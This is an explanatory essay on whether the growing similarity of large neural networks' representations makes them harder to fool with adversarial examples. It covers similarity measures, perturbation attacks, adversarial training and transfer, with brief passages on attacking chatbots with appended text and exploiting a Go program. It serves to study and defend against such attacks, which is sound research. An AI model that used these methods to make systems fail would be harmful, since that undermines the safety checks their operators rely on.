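# Does Representational Convergence with Scale Bring Adversarial Robustness?

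## What it means for models to converge and for a model to be robust

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to organise the same inputs in increasingly similar ways as the networks become larger and more capable. Adversarial robustness is the ability of a network to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Large image models seem to converge a good deal, but they have very little robustness unless they are specially trained for it. Two such models with different designs and different training photographs will arrange a set of pictures in much the same way, with dogs near wolves and both far from buses. Yet a short computation can usually find a change to a picture of a panda, too slight for a person to notice, that makes either model label it as something else. Researchers disagree about whether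 these two facts are related, partly because of what the usual measurements include and leave out.

### Representations and how to compare them

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, one for each of its neurons (often many thousands). The list a layer produces for an input $x$ is the network's representation of $x$ at that layer, written as a vector $f(x)$. The final layer, called the readout, turns the previous layer's vector into a decision such as "panda".

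Researchers compare two networks by looking at how each one relates different inputs to each other. Comparing them neuron by neuron makes little sense, because the twelfth neuron of one network has no particular relation to the twelfth neuron of another, and the two layers may not even be the same size. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of feeding "dog", "cat", "wolf" and "jellyfish" to two language models and checking whether the resulting cluster of vectors has the same shape in both. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, described the procedure to the magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

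*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) hypothesizes that models are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, the paper takes the inner product $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$ as each network's measure of how similar two inputs are, then compares the $K$ of one network with the $K$ of the other. Convergence in this sense means that models become more similar as they get larger, so a group of models may be very similar without converging if the small ones were already as similar to one another as the large ones.

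Their preferred score is the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input $i$ in a set of $n$, let $S_f(i)$ be the $k$ other inputs that network $f$ places closest to it, and $S_g(i)$ the $k$ that network $g$ places closest. The overlap is the share of neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over the inputs:

$$m(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_f(i) \cap S_g(i)|}{k}$$

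A score of 1 means that every input has the same $k$ neighbours in both networks. The score is a local measure because it does not depend on the order of those neighbours, their distances, or how more distant inputs are arranged. Two unrelated networks would score about $k/(n-1)$ rather than zero, because they would share that fraction of their neighbours by chance.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the main global alternative, centered kernel alignment or CKA. Write the activations of one layer as a matrix $X$, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each neuron. Do the same for the other network in a matrix $Y$, and subtract from every column its mean. Linear CKA is then

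$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons, but it equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the pair's similarity in one network times its similarity in the other. CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between two tables of pairwise similarities, and it runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or stretching it evenly in all directions leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately did not go further and ignore every reversible linear distortion. They prove that an index which did so would give the same score to any two representations that each have full rank and at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and some networks have layers that wide.

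### Five photographs, worked by hand

Suppose two models each represent a picture as a single number. Model A puts a beagle at 0, a wolf at 1, a cat at 3, a bus at 8 and a lorry at 10. Model B puts the beagle at 3, the wolf at 0, the cat at 1, the bus at 10 and the lorry at 8. Each picture's two nearest neighbours ($k = 2$) are as follows.

| Photograph | Two nearest in model A | Two nearest in model B | Share in common |
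|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2/2 |
| Wolf | beagle, cat | cat, beagle | 2/2 |
| Cat | wolf, beagle | wolf, beagle | 2/2 |
| Bus | lorry, cat | lorry, beagle | 1/2 |
| Lorry | bus, cat | bus, beagle | 1/2 |

The average of the last column is 0.8, but two unrelated models would reach 0.5 by chance because there are only four other pictures to choose from. The overlap also depends on $k$. If only the nearest neighbour counts, it falls to 0.6, because the models have different nearest neighbours for the beagle (wolf in A, cat in B) and the wolf (beagle in A, cat in B).

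When each representation is one number, linear CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two lists, which here is about 0.74. If the bus and the lorry are moved 90 units further from the animals in both models, no picture's neighbours change, so the overlap stays at 0.8 for $k = 2$ and 0.6 for $k = 1$, but CKA rises to 0.998. The distance between animals and vehicles is now so large that the differences between the models barely affect CKA. CKA gives most weight to the directions along which a representation varies most, so it can come close to its maximum while the models still differ over which animal is most like which.

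Two networks can also agree on every small neighbourhood but arrange the neighbourhoods differently. Huh and colleagues accept this, suggesting that the exact similarity between things as unrelated as an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the difference more weight. It arranges criteria of agreement in a lattice, a partial ordering in which some criteria demand more than others, with neighbour overlap near the bottom and the agreement claimed by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis at the top. A rise in neighbour overlap is therefore weaker evidence for a shared model of the whole world than it may seem.

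Some studies, including Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich's *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), use a stricter measure called the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. If two networks' lists of ten neighbours have five in common, the overlap is 0.5 but the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

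### What the scores leave out

Both measures start from a finite list of inputs. To compare 78 vision models with one another, Huh and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from the validation set of Places-365, a dataset of scenes, and set $k$ to 10. Chance agreement is then about 1%. To compare vision models with language models, they used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. These are all ordinary inputs, of the kind used to train and test models, and nobody had searched for them to make a model fail.

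The choice of list matters even when all the inputs are ordinary. Christopher Wolfram, who studies representational similarity at the University of Chicago, told Quanta Magazine that a result on one dataset does not show how it generalises, and wondered what would happen with "some weirder dataset". Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the Wikipedia pictures and their captions contain very similar information by design. The limitation is more serious for robustness, because the table of similarities covers only the listed photographs and leaves out even a copy of one with a few pixel values altered. Two networks could therefore score a perfect 1 on a thousand pictures and still treat the altered copies in entirely different ways.

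Similar representations also don't guarantee the same answers, because each network has its own readout. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of the field, separates representational measures of similarity from functional ones, which compare the networks' outputs, and treats each kind as a partial view. The simplest functional measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs to which two models give the same label.

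### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that adding a "hardly perceptible perturbation" to an image could make a classifier fail. They found the perturbation by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered in this way, so that the model gets it wrong although a person would judge it as before. In the standard illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a classifier recognises a panda in one picture but gives another answer for a second picture that looks identical.

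For a formal definition, let $h(x)$ be the model's answer and $y$ the correct one, with $h(x) = y$ before the attack. An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ for which

$$h(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \epsilon$$

The norm $\lVert \delta \rVert_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. This limit is a proxy for the condition about human judgement, which no one can compute. An attack keeps the network fixed and looks for a suitable change $\delta$ to the picture by maximising the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the network.

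*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes can have large effects mainly because networks behave in a largely linear way. Suppose the score for the correct answer is purely linear, $w \cdot x$, and each number in the image may change by at most $\epsilon$. The worst possible change lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one, so the score drops by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a great many tiny changes add up in the same direction, whereas random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

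The most common limit for images is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which restricts the largest change to any single number. Image files usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and models rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight steps, or about 3% of the range. Other studies limit the Euclidean ($L_2$) length of the whole change. Klabunde and colleagues use models trained for $L_2$ limits between 0.25 and 3. The two scales are easy to confuse, but changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of about 12, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and limit.

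*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple algorithms almost perfectly detect images altered at the 8/255 limit, and called this setting unrealistically strong. That is a fair objection to using the limit to test whether a real attacker would get past a defended system, but it is weaker when studying what a model has learned, because the model still misclassifies a picture that a person recognizes correctly.

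Text needs different limits because it is made of discrete words or word fragments, which can't be changed by a small percentage. Replacing or deleting even one word may change a sentence's meaning. If an attack deletes "not", for example, the model's new answer may be correct. Researchers might cap the number of words or characters that an attack can replace, or require that readers still find the same meaning. With chatbots, they often let the attacker add almost any text to a request and instead limit the number of attempts or the amount of computation. In these tests, failure usually means that the model complies with a request it should refuse. Percentages from image tests and chatbot tests therefore can't be compared directly.

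### How researchers score robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally it would count an input only if the model answers correctly for every permitted $\delta$:

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,h(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \ \lVert\delta\rVert_p \leq \epsilon\,\big]$$

No one can check every allowed perturbation of a large image, because at 8/255 each of the 150,528 values has up to 17 possible settings. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the input is vulnerable, but when the attacks fail, the model may be robust at that point or they may have missed a perturbation that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack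 may lower it.

The gap has been large enough to mislead people. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard public benchmark for image classifiers, starts from the observation that faulty evaluations tend to overestimate robustness. It tests models with AutoAttack, a collection of white-box attacks, which use the network's internal workings, and black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. In a large-scale study, AutoAttack improved on almost all of the original evaluations by finding failures they had missed. The benchmark also invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular defence, since a defence may withstand AutoAttack but few other attacks.

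Attack success rate is the share of the inputs a model handled correctly before an attack that it fails on under the attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly and an attack breaks 270 of them. Its ordinary accuracy is 90%, its robust accuracy is 63% and the attack success rate is 30%. Papers on images usually report robust accuracy, while papers on language models more often report attack success rate. A low attack success rate, like a high robust accuracy, may reflect a poor attack.

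The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes it as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \leq \epsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner problem is the attack, which looks for the worst permitted change to each training input. The outer problem is ordinary training of the network's parameters $\theta$ on the altered inputs. The worst change depends on the parameters, which training keeps adjusting. Under Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation that the paper cites, a training step on the altered inputs is still a valid step on the combined problem if the functions are smooth and the attack finds the maximum. A larger $\epsilon$ gives a more robust model but, as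 Klabunde and colleagues note, usually a less accurate one on normal images. Goodfellow and colleagues, however, found that an early form of the method reduced a network's error on normal images from MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits.

An attack transfers when it is made against one model and also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues observed early on that a perturbation that fooled one network could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Transfer allows an attacker to use a model whose workings are public to attack one whose workings are secret. It also suggests that models that share a skill may share a weakness.

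### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), proposed a related idea about convergence, the natural abstraction hypothesis, some years before the Platonic one. An abstraction here is a summary of some part of the world that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what is needed to predict things elsewhere. For example, predicting how a gas will push on a distant piston requires its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of each molecule. Similarly, the rotation angle of a gear in a gearbox can replace a description of all its atoms.

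Wentworth's hypothesis makes two claims. The first, about the world, is that for most systems, the information that matters far away has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Once this low-dimensional summary is known, the remaining details of one part provide almost no further information about distant parts. *Natural Abstractions*, a review by other researchers who checked their understanding with Wentworth, puts this as the claim that "our universe abstracts well". A physical simulation could in principle test it without any learning system. The second claim, about learners, is that a wide variety of them, human and artificial, will arrive at approximately the same summaries. Wentworth adds that these summaries are the everyday concepts people use, such as trees and cars. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because some learners might predict successfully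 without using these summaries.

Measurements of representational similarity provide only indirect evidence about the claim about learners. A high score shows that two networks group the same photographs together, but they may do so using different features, such as a dog's shape in one network and the texture of its fur in the other. Klabunde and colleagues warn that similarity measures do not detect such differences when the resulting representations are alike.

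### Bounded attacks and open-ended search

The attacks described so far begin with a real input, whose correct label is known, and stay close to it. Optimising against a concept can also take a much freer form. Let $s_c(x)$ be the score that a model gives to input $x$ for concept $c$, say "dog". An open-ended search looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \, s_c(x)$$

over all possible inputs, with no starting photograph and no limit on distance. A bounded attack asks whether a model's judgement is stable near things it already handles well. An open-ended search asks whether the thing the model considers most dog-like of all is in fact a dog. Success on the bounded test does not settle the other question, since a classifier with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 could still give its highest dog score to a pattern that resembles nothing, far from any photograph in the test set.

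Some procedures fall in between, such as the image inversion used by Klabunde and colleagues. It changes a seed picture of one class, with no limit on the size of the change, until the picture's representation nearly matches that of a target picture from another class. With normally trained networks, the finished picture still looks almost exactly like the seed. With adversarially trained networks, it contains recognisable parts of the target, such as the fins of a fish. The distinction is thus about which changes a procedure allows, and does not predict how large a change it will need.

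There are three competing views on how convergence affects robustness. The most hopeful is that convergence should make models more robust, because models that approach an accurate picture of the world ought to lose the quirks that attacks exploit. A more sceptical view is that convergence has little effect on robustness, because models agree on ordinary inputs and attacks use other kinds. The pessimistic view is that models that grow alike come to share their weaknesses, so an attack that works on one also works on many others.

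## The view that convergence should make models more robust

Few authors defend the whole argument behind the hopeful view, although most of its parts have defenders. It runs as follows:

1. Larger and more general models face pressures that push them toward a single representation.
2. This representation reflects structure in the world, and is not an accident of any one model.
3. Adversarial examples exploit a mismatch between the concept a network has learned and the real concept.
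4. The mismatch should therefore shrink as models grow, and so should their vulnerability.

Huh and colleagues argue that the pressures exist and lead models to a statistical model of reality. Wentworth, in his natural abstraction hypothesis, also locates the shared structure in the world. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli defend a version of the mismatch claim in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

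The conclusion that convergence should make models more robust is largely a reconstruction, though some people hold parts of it. Huh and colleagues suggest that larger models should make fewer false statements and exaggerate the biases in their data less, provided that the data are diverse and lose little information about the world. Adam Gleave of the non-profit FAR.AI comes close to extending this claim to deliberate attacks, specifically those that add a string of text, often gibberish, to the end of a prompt. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) said, "If you've got the right representation, this should be fine". But he expects developers to need adversarial training as well. In his experiments, that training carried over better to a new type of attack in larger models. He also thinks that attacks which work more like social engineering may get worse as models become more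 capable and pick up more spurious correlations.

### Three pressures toward one representation

Huh and colleagues call the first pressure the multitask scaling hypothesis. Each task a model must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain as tasks are added. A network that only has to tell cows from camels can do well by checking whether the background is grass or sand. If it must also recognise cows on beaches, judge distances and match pictures to captions, the background is no longer enough, and its representation has to include some information about the animal. More training data has the same effect, because each example is a further constraint.

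The capacity hypothesis says that larger networks converge because they can express better representations. If one representation is the best possible for a given training objective, two small networks may both be unable to express it and may learn different approximations. Two large networks can both get close to it, and therefore to each other, even if their designs differ. This requires enough data and a training process that is good at finding the optimum. Networks with different objectives will converge only if those objectives have similar optima.

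Size also creates a problem for convergence, because a large network can fit the same data in more ways than a small one. Huh and colleagues answer this with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that deep networks tend to find simple fits and that this tendency grows stronger with size. Some of this bias comes from deliberate penalties, such as weight decay, which discourages large parameters, but Huh and colleagues argue that networks also favour simple solutions without them.

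Huh and colleagues use these pressures only to explain convergence, but each also suggests a reason to expect robustness. Training on more tasks penalises shortcuts such as relying on the grassy background. A network with more capacity can express the real concept instead of a rough substitute. A preference for simplicity should discourage class boundaries that bend sharply around individual photographs.

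The argument applies only to models trained for many purposes. Huh and colleagues accept that specialised systems may do better with shortcuts, or even with representations "detached from reality". Much of the early evidence on adversarial examples comes from image classifiers with a single task, so a defender of the argument could say that these are the wrong models to test it on.

### Structure in the world or in the data

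Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical example of how different learners could arrive at the same structure. They imagine a world of discrete events, each of which can appear as an image, a sentence or some other observation. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such learner gives two observations an inner product equal, up to a constant, to

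$$K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(x_a, x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}$$

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If plates and forks each appear in 10% of scenes and both appear in 5%, they occur together five times as often as the 1% expected by chance, so their pointwise mutual information is $\log 5$, or about 1.6.

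If every event has exactly one image and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images as for sentences. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same table of similarities, even though neither was trained on the other's data. But real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not strictly cover such cases.

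A more general reason comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the same low-dimensional summary is useful to any learner, whatever its design, that needs to make predictions about trees.

Others explain convergence without appealing to the structure of the world. James Betker of OpenAI, in a note reproduced by Willison (2024), wrote that nearly all sufficiently large models converge to the same point after enough training on the same dataset. He concluded that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour. The online essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares learned concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes separately because both need to swim fast. On this account, models share concepts because they face similar pressures in similar environments, and they may stop sharing them if the architecture or training changes. Evidence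 that models are alike fits this account as well as it fits natural abstractions.

Even researchers who are convinced that representations converge disagree about what they converge to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on the endpoint. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question whether the convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. Another online essay, *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, argues that scale leads to objective representations less automatically than the convergence hypotheses suggest. It also argues that shared data does not fully explain convergence, because regularities in how the world changes over time also constrain what models learn.

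Whether convergence makes models more robust depends on which explanation is right. If photographers usually take pictures of cows on grass, every model trained on those pictures may learn to rely on grass to recognize cows. The models would agree and describe their dataset accurately, but all share a flawed concept of a cow.

### Attacks as a sign of mismatched concepts

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the gap between a network's concepts and human ones. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a concept, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To collect samples, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network's confidence passes the threshold. They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in. One of their two measures is the participation ratio:

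$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10.

The first experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures made up of 3,072 numbers each. Real pictures of one class had a participation ratio of about 10. A standard network had 95% accuracy on ordinary pictures and a robust accuracy of zero, and the images it assigned to one class had a participation ratio of about 3,000. The network therefore classifies as cats a vast range of images that look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this set fills so much of the space of images that a picture of a dog must lie close to it.

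They illustrate this with a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid at a random position. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 (a distance of about 22) when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 (a distance of about 7) when it has all 3,072. For images of this size, the largest change allowed under the 8/255 limit has a length of only about 1.7, so the toy model shows why more dimensions would help an attacker but does not fully account for real attacks.

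The paper's more direct evidence comes from 18 real networks, where robust accuracy was higher when the dimension was lower, as the mismatch account predicts. Even for the most robust networks, though, the dimension was far higher than that of the real pictures. The method probably overstates this gap somewhat, because it represents the human concept with photographs from a dataset, and a person would also recognize a cat in a drawing or in a photograph with faint noise added.

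The results for CLIP are some evidence against the hopeful view. CLIP was trained with a contrastive objective to match images with text from a massive dataset, so it is much closer than a CIFAR-10 classifier to the general learners that Huh and colleagues have in mind. For prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", its perceptual manifolds had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A prompt of random letters gave much the same result. The search also required images to reach a similarity score of 0.6 with the prompt, about twice what real photographs usually score against simple descriptions. Broad training had not closed the gap in this model, but it is only one fairly small version of CLIP, so the results cannot show whether the gap narrows with size.

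### Natural concepts as attractors

The hopeful view requires a network's concepts to be more than roughly right. Wentworth hypothesizes only that learners arrive at approximately the same summaries. A network's concept of "tree" could fit that hypothesis by being right about almost everything, yet still include a few strange patterns that an attacker could look for.

Some people discussing the hypothesis online have considered a stronger reading, in which natural concepts are attractors, meaning states that a system moves toward from any nearby starting point. The space of possible concepts contains countless near-copies of "tree", but on this reading none of them is stable. A near-copy causes errors wherever it differs from the real concept, and the network needs extra machinery to represent the exceptions. Training that rewards accuracy and simplicity should therefore move the network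 from the near-copy to the real concept, leaving an attacker with nothing to exploit.

The online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes a similar expectation about Go programs. Its writer had been "utterly certain" that these programs would learn the game's basic concepts robustly, until researchers trained an opponent that exploited what seems to be a faulty rule in a leading program. The program's creator thinks the rule would work in over 99.9% of cases.

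A near-copy is unstable only if the training data contain enough cases where it gives the wrong answer and the real concept is not much harder for the network to compute. Suppose the near-copy and the real concept differ on one training example in a million. Switching to the real concept would then improve accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. If the near-copy is even slightly simpler to compute, the network may keep it, in which case the bias toward simplicity has favoured the wrong concept.

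Similarity scores can't show whether this has happened. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the difficulty to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If something in an animal's brain responds to cows and to some horses at night, it might represent "cow" and sometimes be mistaken, or "cow or horse at night" and never be mistaken. The paper argues that methods based on covariance, including those that Huh and colleagues used, cannot settle such questions.

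### From average error to worst-case error

The hopeful view would not need attractors if a model that is nearly right on ordinary inputs were also nearly right on every input that a search could reach from them. The argument depends most on this step, which is also the hardest to justify. Ordinary testing estimates a model's average error, while an attacker cares about its worst-case error, which is one minus its true robust accuracy. These can differ greatly. Suppose that for every photograph, a model misclassifies one in a billion of the altered versions that the 8/255 limit permits. A test on one randomly chosen version of each of a million photographs will almost certainly find no errors. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can have up to $17^{150{,}528}$ such versions, a number with about 185,000 digits, and a billionth of that is still enormous. Every photograph therefore has versions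 that fool the model, and the model's robust accuracy against a perfect attack is zero. If a larger model makes a thousand times fewer errors, its average error falls to one in a trillion, but its robust accuracy is still zero. Real attacks can find such rare failures because they follow the slope of the model's loss instead of guessing at random.

Average error would say more about the worst case if the model's error could only change slowly from one input to the next. Let $g(x)$ be the difference between the model's score for a concept and the score that a perfect model would give. If $|g(x)|$ is at most $\eta$ for a certain photograph, and $g$ can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then for any change of length $\epsilon$ or less

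$$|g(x+\delta)| \leq \eta + L\epsilon$$

Better performance on ordinary inputs mainly lowers $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $L = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit on the error is 5.1. Reducing $\eta$ tenfold lowers the limit only to 5.01. To guarantee robustness in this way, training would have to lower $L$ as well.

The bias toward simplicity seems the most likely of the three pressures toward convergence to make models more robust, because simple functions are often smooth. But simple functions aren't necessarily robust. Linear functions are among the simplest, and Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks.

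The proof about contrastive learners doesn't help here either, because it determines the similarities only between observations that occur. An altered photograph that almost never occurs has almost no effect on the statistics behind those similarities, so two learners could both satisfy the theorem and treat the photograph differently. The readout is another possible source of failure. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) notes that earlier work proved that networks can have similar representations without behaving similarly.

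### What the view predicts

If convergence makes models more robust, then among models trained by the same method, those with more similar representations should be more robust. The training method has to be the same because adversarial training might affect both similarity and robustness without either one causing the other.

Existing studies of similarity to humans offer some support. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) analyzed 491 vision models in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* and found that the models most aligned with people were more robust to changes in the type of data and to natural adversarial examples, which are usually unaltered photographs that happen to fool classifiers. The link looks weaker for deliberate attacks. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) ran AutoAttack on 118 models and found only a weak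 correlation between robustness and average alignment with biological vision, though some individual benchmarks, especially those that measure sensitivity to texture or shape, predicted robustness strongly.

Both studies compare models with people instead of with one another, and Hoak and colleagues tested models trained in different ways. A better test would use models that differ only in size. If their neighbour overlap rose with size but their robust accuracy under strong attack did not, that would be strong evidence against the view that convergence should make models more robust.

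A second prediction is that the attacks that still work should increasingly change what a person sees. To make a model mistake an elephant for a dinosaur, an attacker would have to make the picture look more like a dinosaur, and it would then hardly count as an adversarial example. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported a similar effect in adversarially trained models. When the attack could make large changes, people could often see the results as examples of the other class. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an attack on classifiers that Fort and colleagues built to examine each image at several resolutions. The attack turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes.

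These examples come from special training or design, whereas the hopeful view implies that ordinary models should show the same effect as they grow. The result also depends on the strength of the attack, since a weak one might find only the obvious changes and miss the subtle ones.

The last prediction is that weaknesses peculiar to one model should disappear before weaknesses that many models share. Suppose that attacks on a small model succeed on 80 out of 100 images, and that 24 of the altered images also fool a second model, while the other 56 depend on quirks of the first. If, for a larger pair of models, only 10 images depend on such quirks and 20 exploit shared weaknesses, attacks succeed on 30 images, and the proportion that transfer rises from 30% to 67%. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper on attacks and defences, also predicts that adversarial examples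 will transfer more readily if representations converge. More transfer is therefore compatible with both the hopeful and the pessimistic view, but the hopeful view also requires the total number of successful attacks to fall.

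## The view that agreement on ordinary inputs says little about attacks

Sceptics point out that researchers measure similarity on ordinary photographs but measure robustness on inputs chosen to fool the network. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Training shapes how a network behaves in that part, so we should expect good networks to agree there. An attack can move an image out of that part in thousands of directions, and neither the training data nor a similarity score does much to constrain the network's output outside it. On this view, models could keep converging as they grow without becoming harder to attack.

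### Two classifiers that agree on all their data

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an input consists of many numbers, but the data vary along only one direction. The first number, $s$, is 1 for every dog and −1 for every bus. The remaining numbers, written together as $z$, are always zero. Two linear classifiers have the weights $(1, 10u)$ and $(1, 10v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 within $z$, so their scores are

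$$f(s,z) = s + 10\,u\cdot z \qquad\qquad g(s,z) = s + 10\,v\cdot z$$

A positive score means "dog". $z$ is zero on the data, so both classifiers give every dog a score of 1 and every bus a score of −1. They make no mistakes and their CKA is 1. Their neighbour overlap is also 1 if both break ties the same way.

The distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector. Here that length is $\sqrt{1^2+10^2}=\sqrt{101}$, so a change of length $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, brings any dog to the boundary of either classifier, and a slightly longer change makes the classifier label it a bus. A third classifier that used only $s$ would withstand any change shorter than 1, and it would also score a perfect 1 for similarity with the other two.

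The shortest change that brings a dog to the boundary of $f$ is $\delta = -(1, 10u)/101$. The same change alters the score of $g$ by

$$-\frac{1 + 100\,(u\cdot v)}{101}$$

so its effect on $g$ depends entirely on how $u$ and $v$ relate to each other.

| Relation between $u$ and $v$ | $u \cdot v$ | Dog's score under $g$ after the attack on $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 1 | 0 (the attack transfers fully) |
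| 60 degrees apart | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Perpendicular | 0 | 0.99 |
| Opposite | −1 | 1.98 |

A perfect similarity score thus fits a weakness that both classifiers share as well as one that they do not share at all.

Adding noisy copies of the data to the comparison would help only a little. Suppose $z$ contains 3,071 numbers, about as many as a small colour picture, and each copy has random noise of length 1 in $z$, ten times the length of the attack. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to $u$, so the noise typically changes the score of $f$ by only 0.18. For perpendicular $u$ and $v$, the CKA falls from 1 to about 0.94, and both classifiers still classify practically every copy correctly.

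Ordinary training may leave such weights in place. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights of a linear classifier by adding multiples of the training inputs. Those inputs are zero throughout $z$, so the weights on $z$ keep their initial values, which can differ between classifiers. A penalty on large weights would shrink them towards zero and produce the robust third classifier, so in this example the pressure toward simplicity that the hopeful view relies on does lead to robustness.

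Real photographs, however, vary at least slightly in almost every direction. If a direction with very little variation helps separate the training classes, a network has to give it a large weight to use it, and a penalty on weights only partly discourages this.

### Earlier explanations from geometry

Geometric explanations of adversarial examples appeared soon after the examples were discovered. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), contrasts two early ones. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the space of images is densely scattered with small pockets of improbable inputs that the network gets wrong. Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that the decision boundary is tilted, so that it passes close to the data along directions in which the data vary little. The classifiers $f$ and $g$ are an extreme case of this tilt. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial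 Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that Tanay and Griffin's mathematical analysis covered only linear classifiers.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a low-dimensional, possibly curved surface in the space of images. A boundary can classify every point on the surface correctly and still misclassify many points just beside it. An attacker has more directions off the surface to try when its codimension, the dimension of the whole space minus that of the surface, is higher. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also found that some learning algorithms are less sensitive to codimension than others, so robustness depends on the algorithm as well as the shape of the data.

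Some adversarial examples lie on the surface. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* summarises work by Stutz and colleagues, who regarded these as ordinary generalisation errors. If they are right, a better model should make fewer of these errors, and the sceptical view applies only to adversarial examples that lie off the surface.

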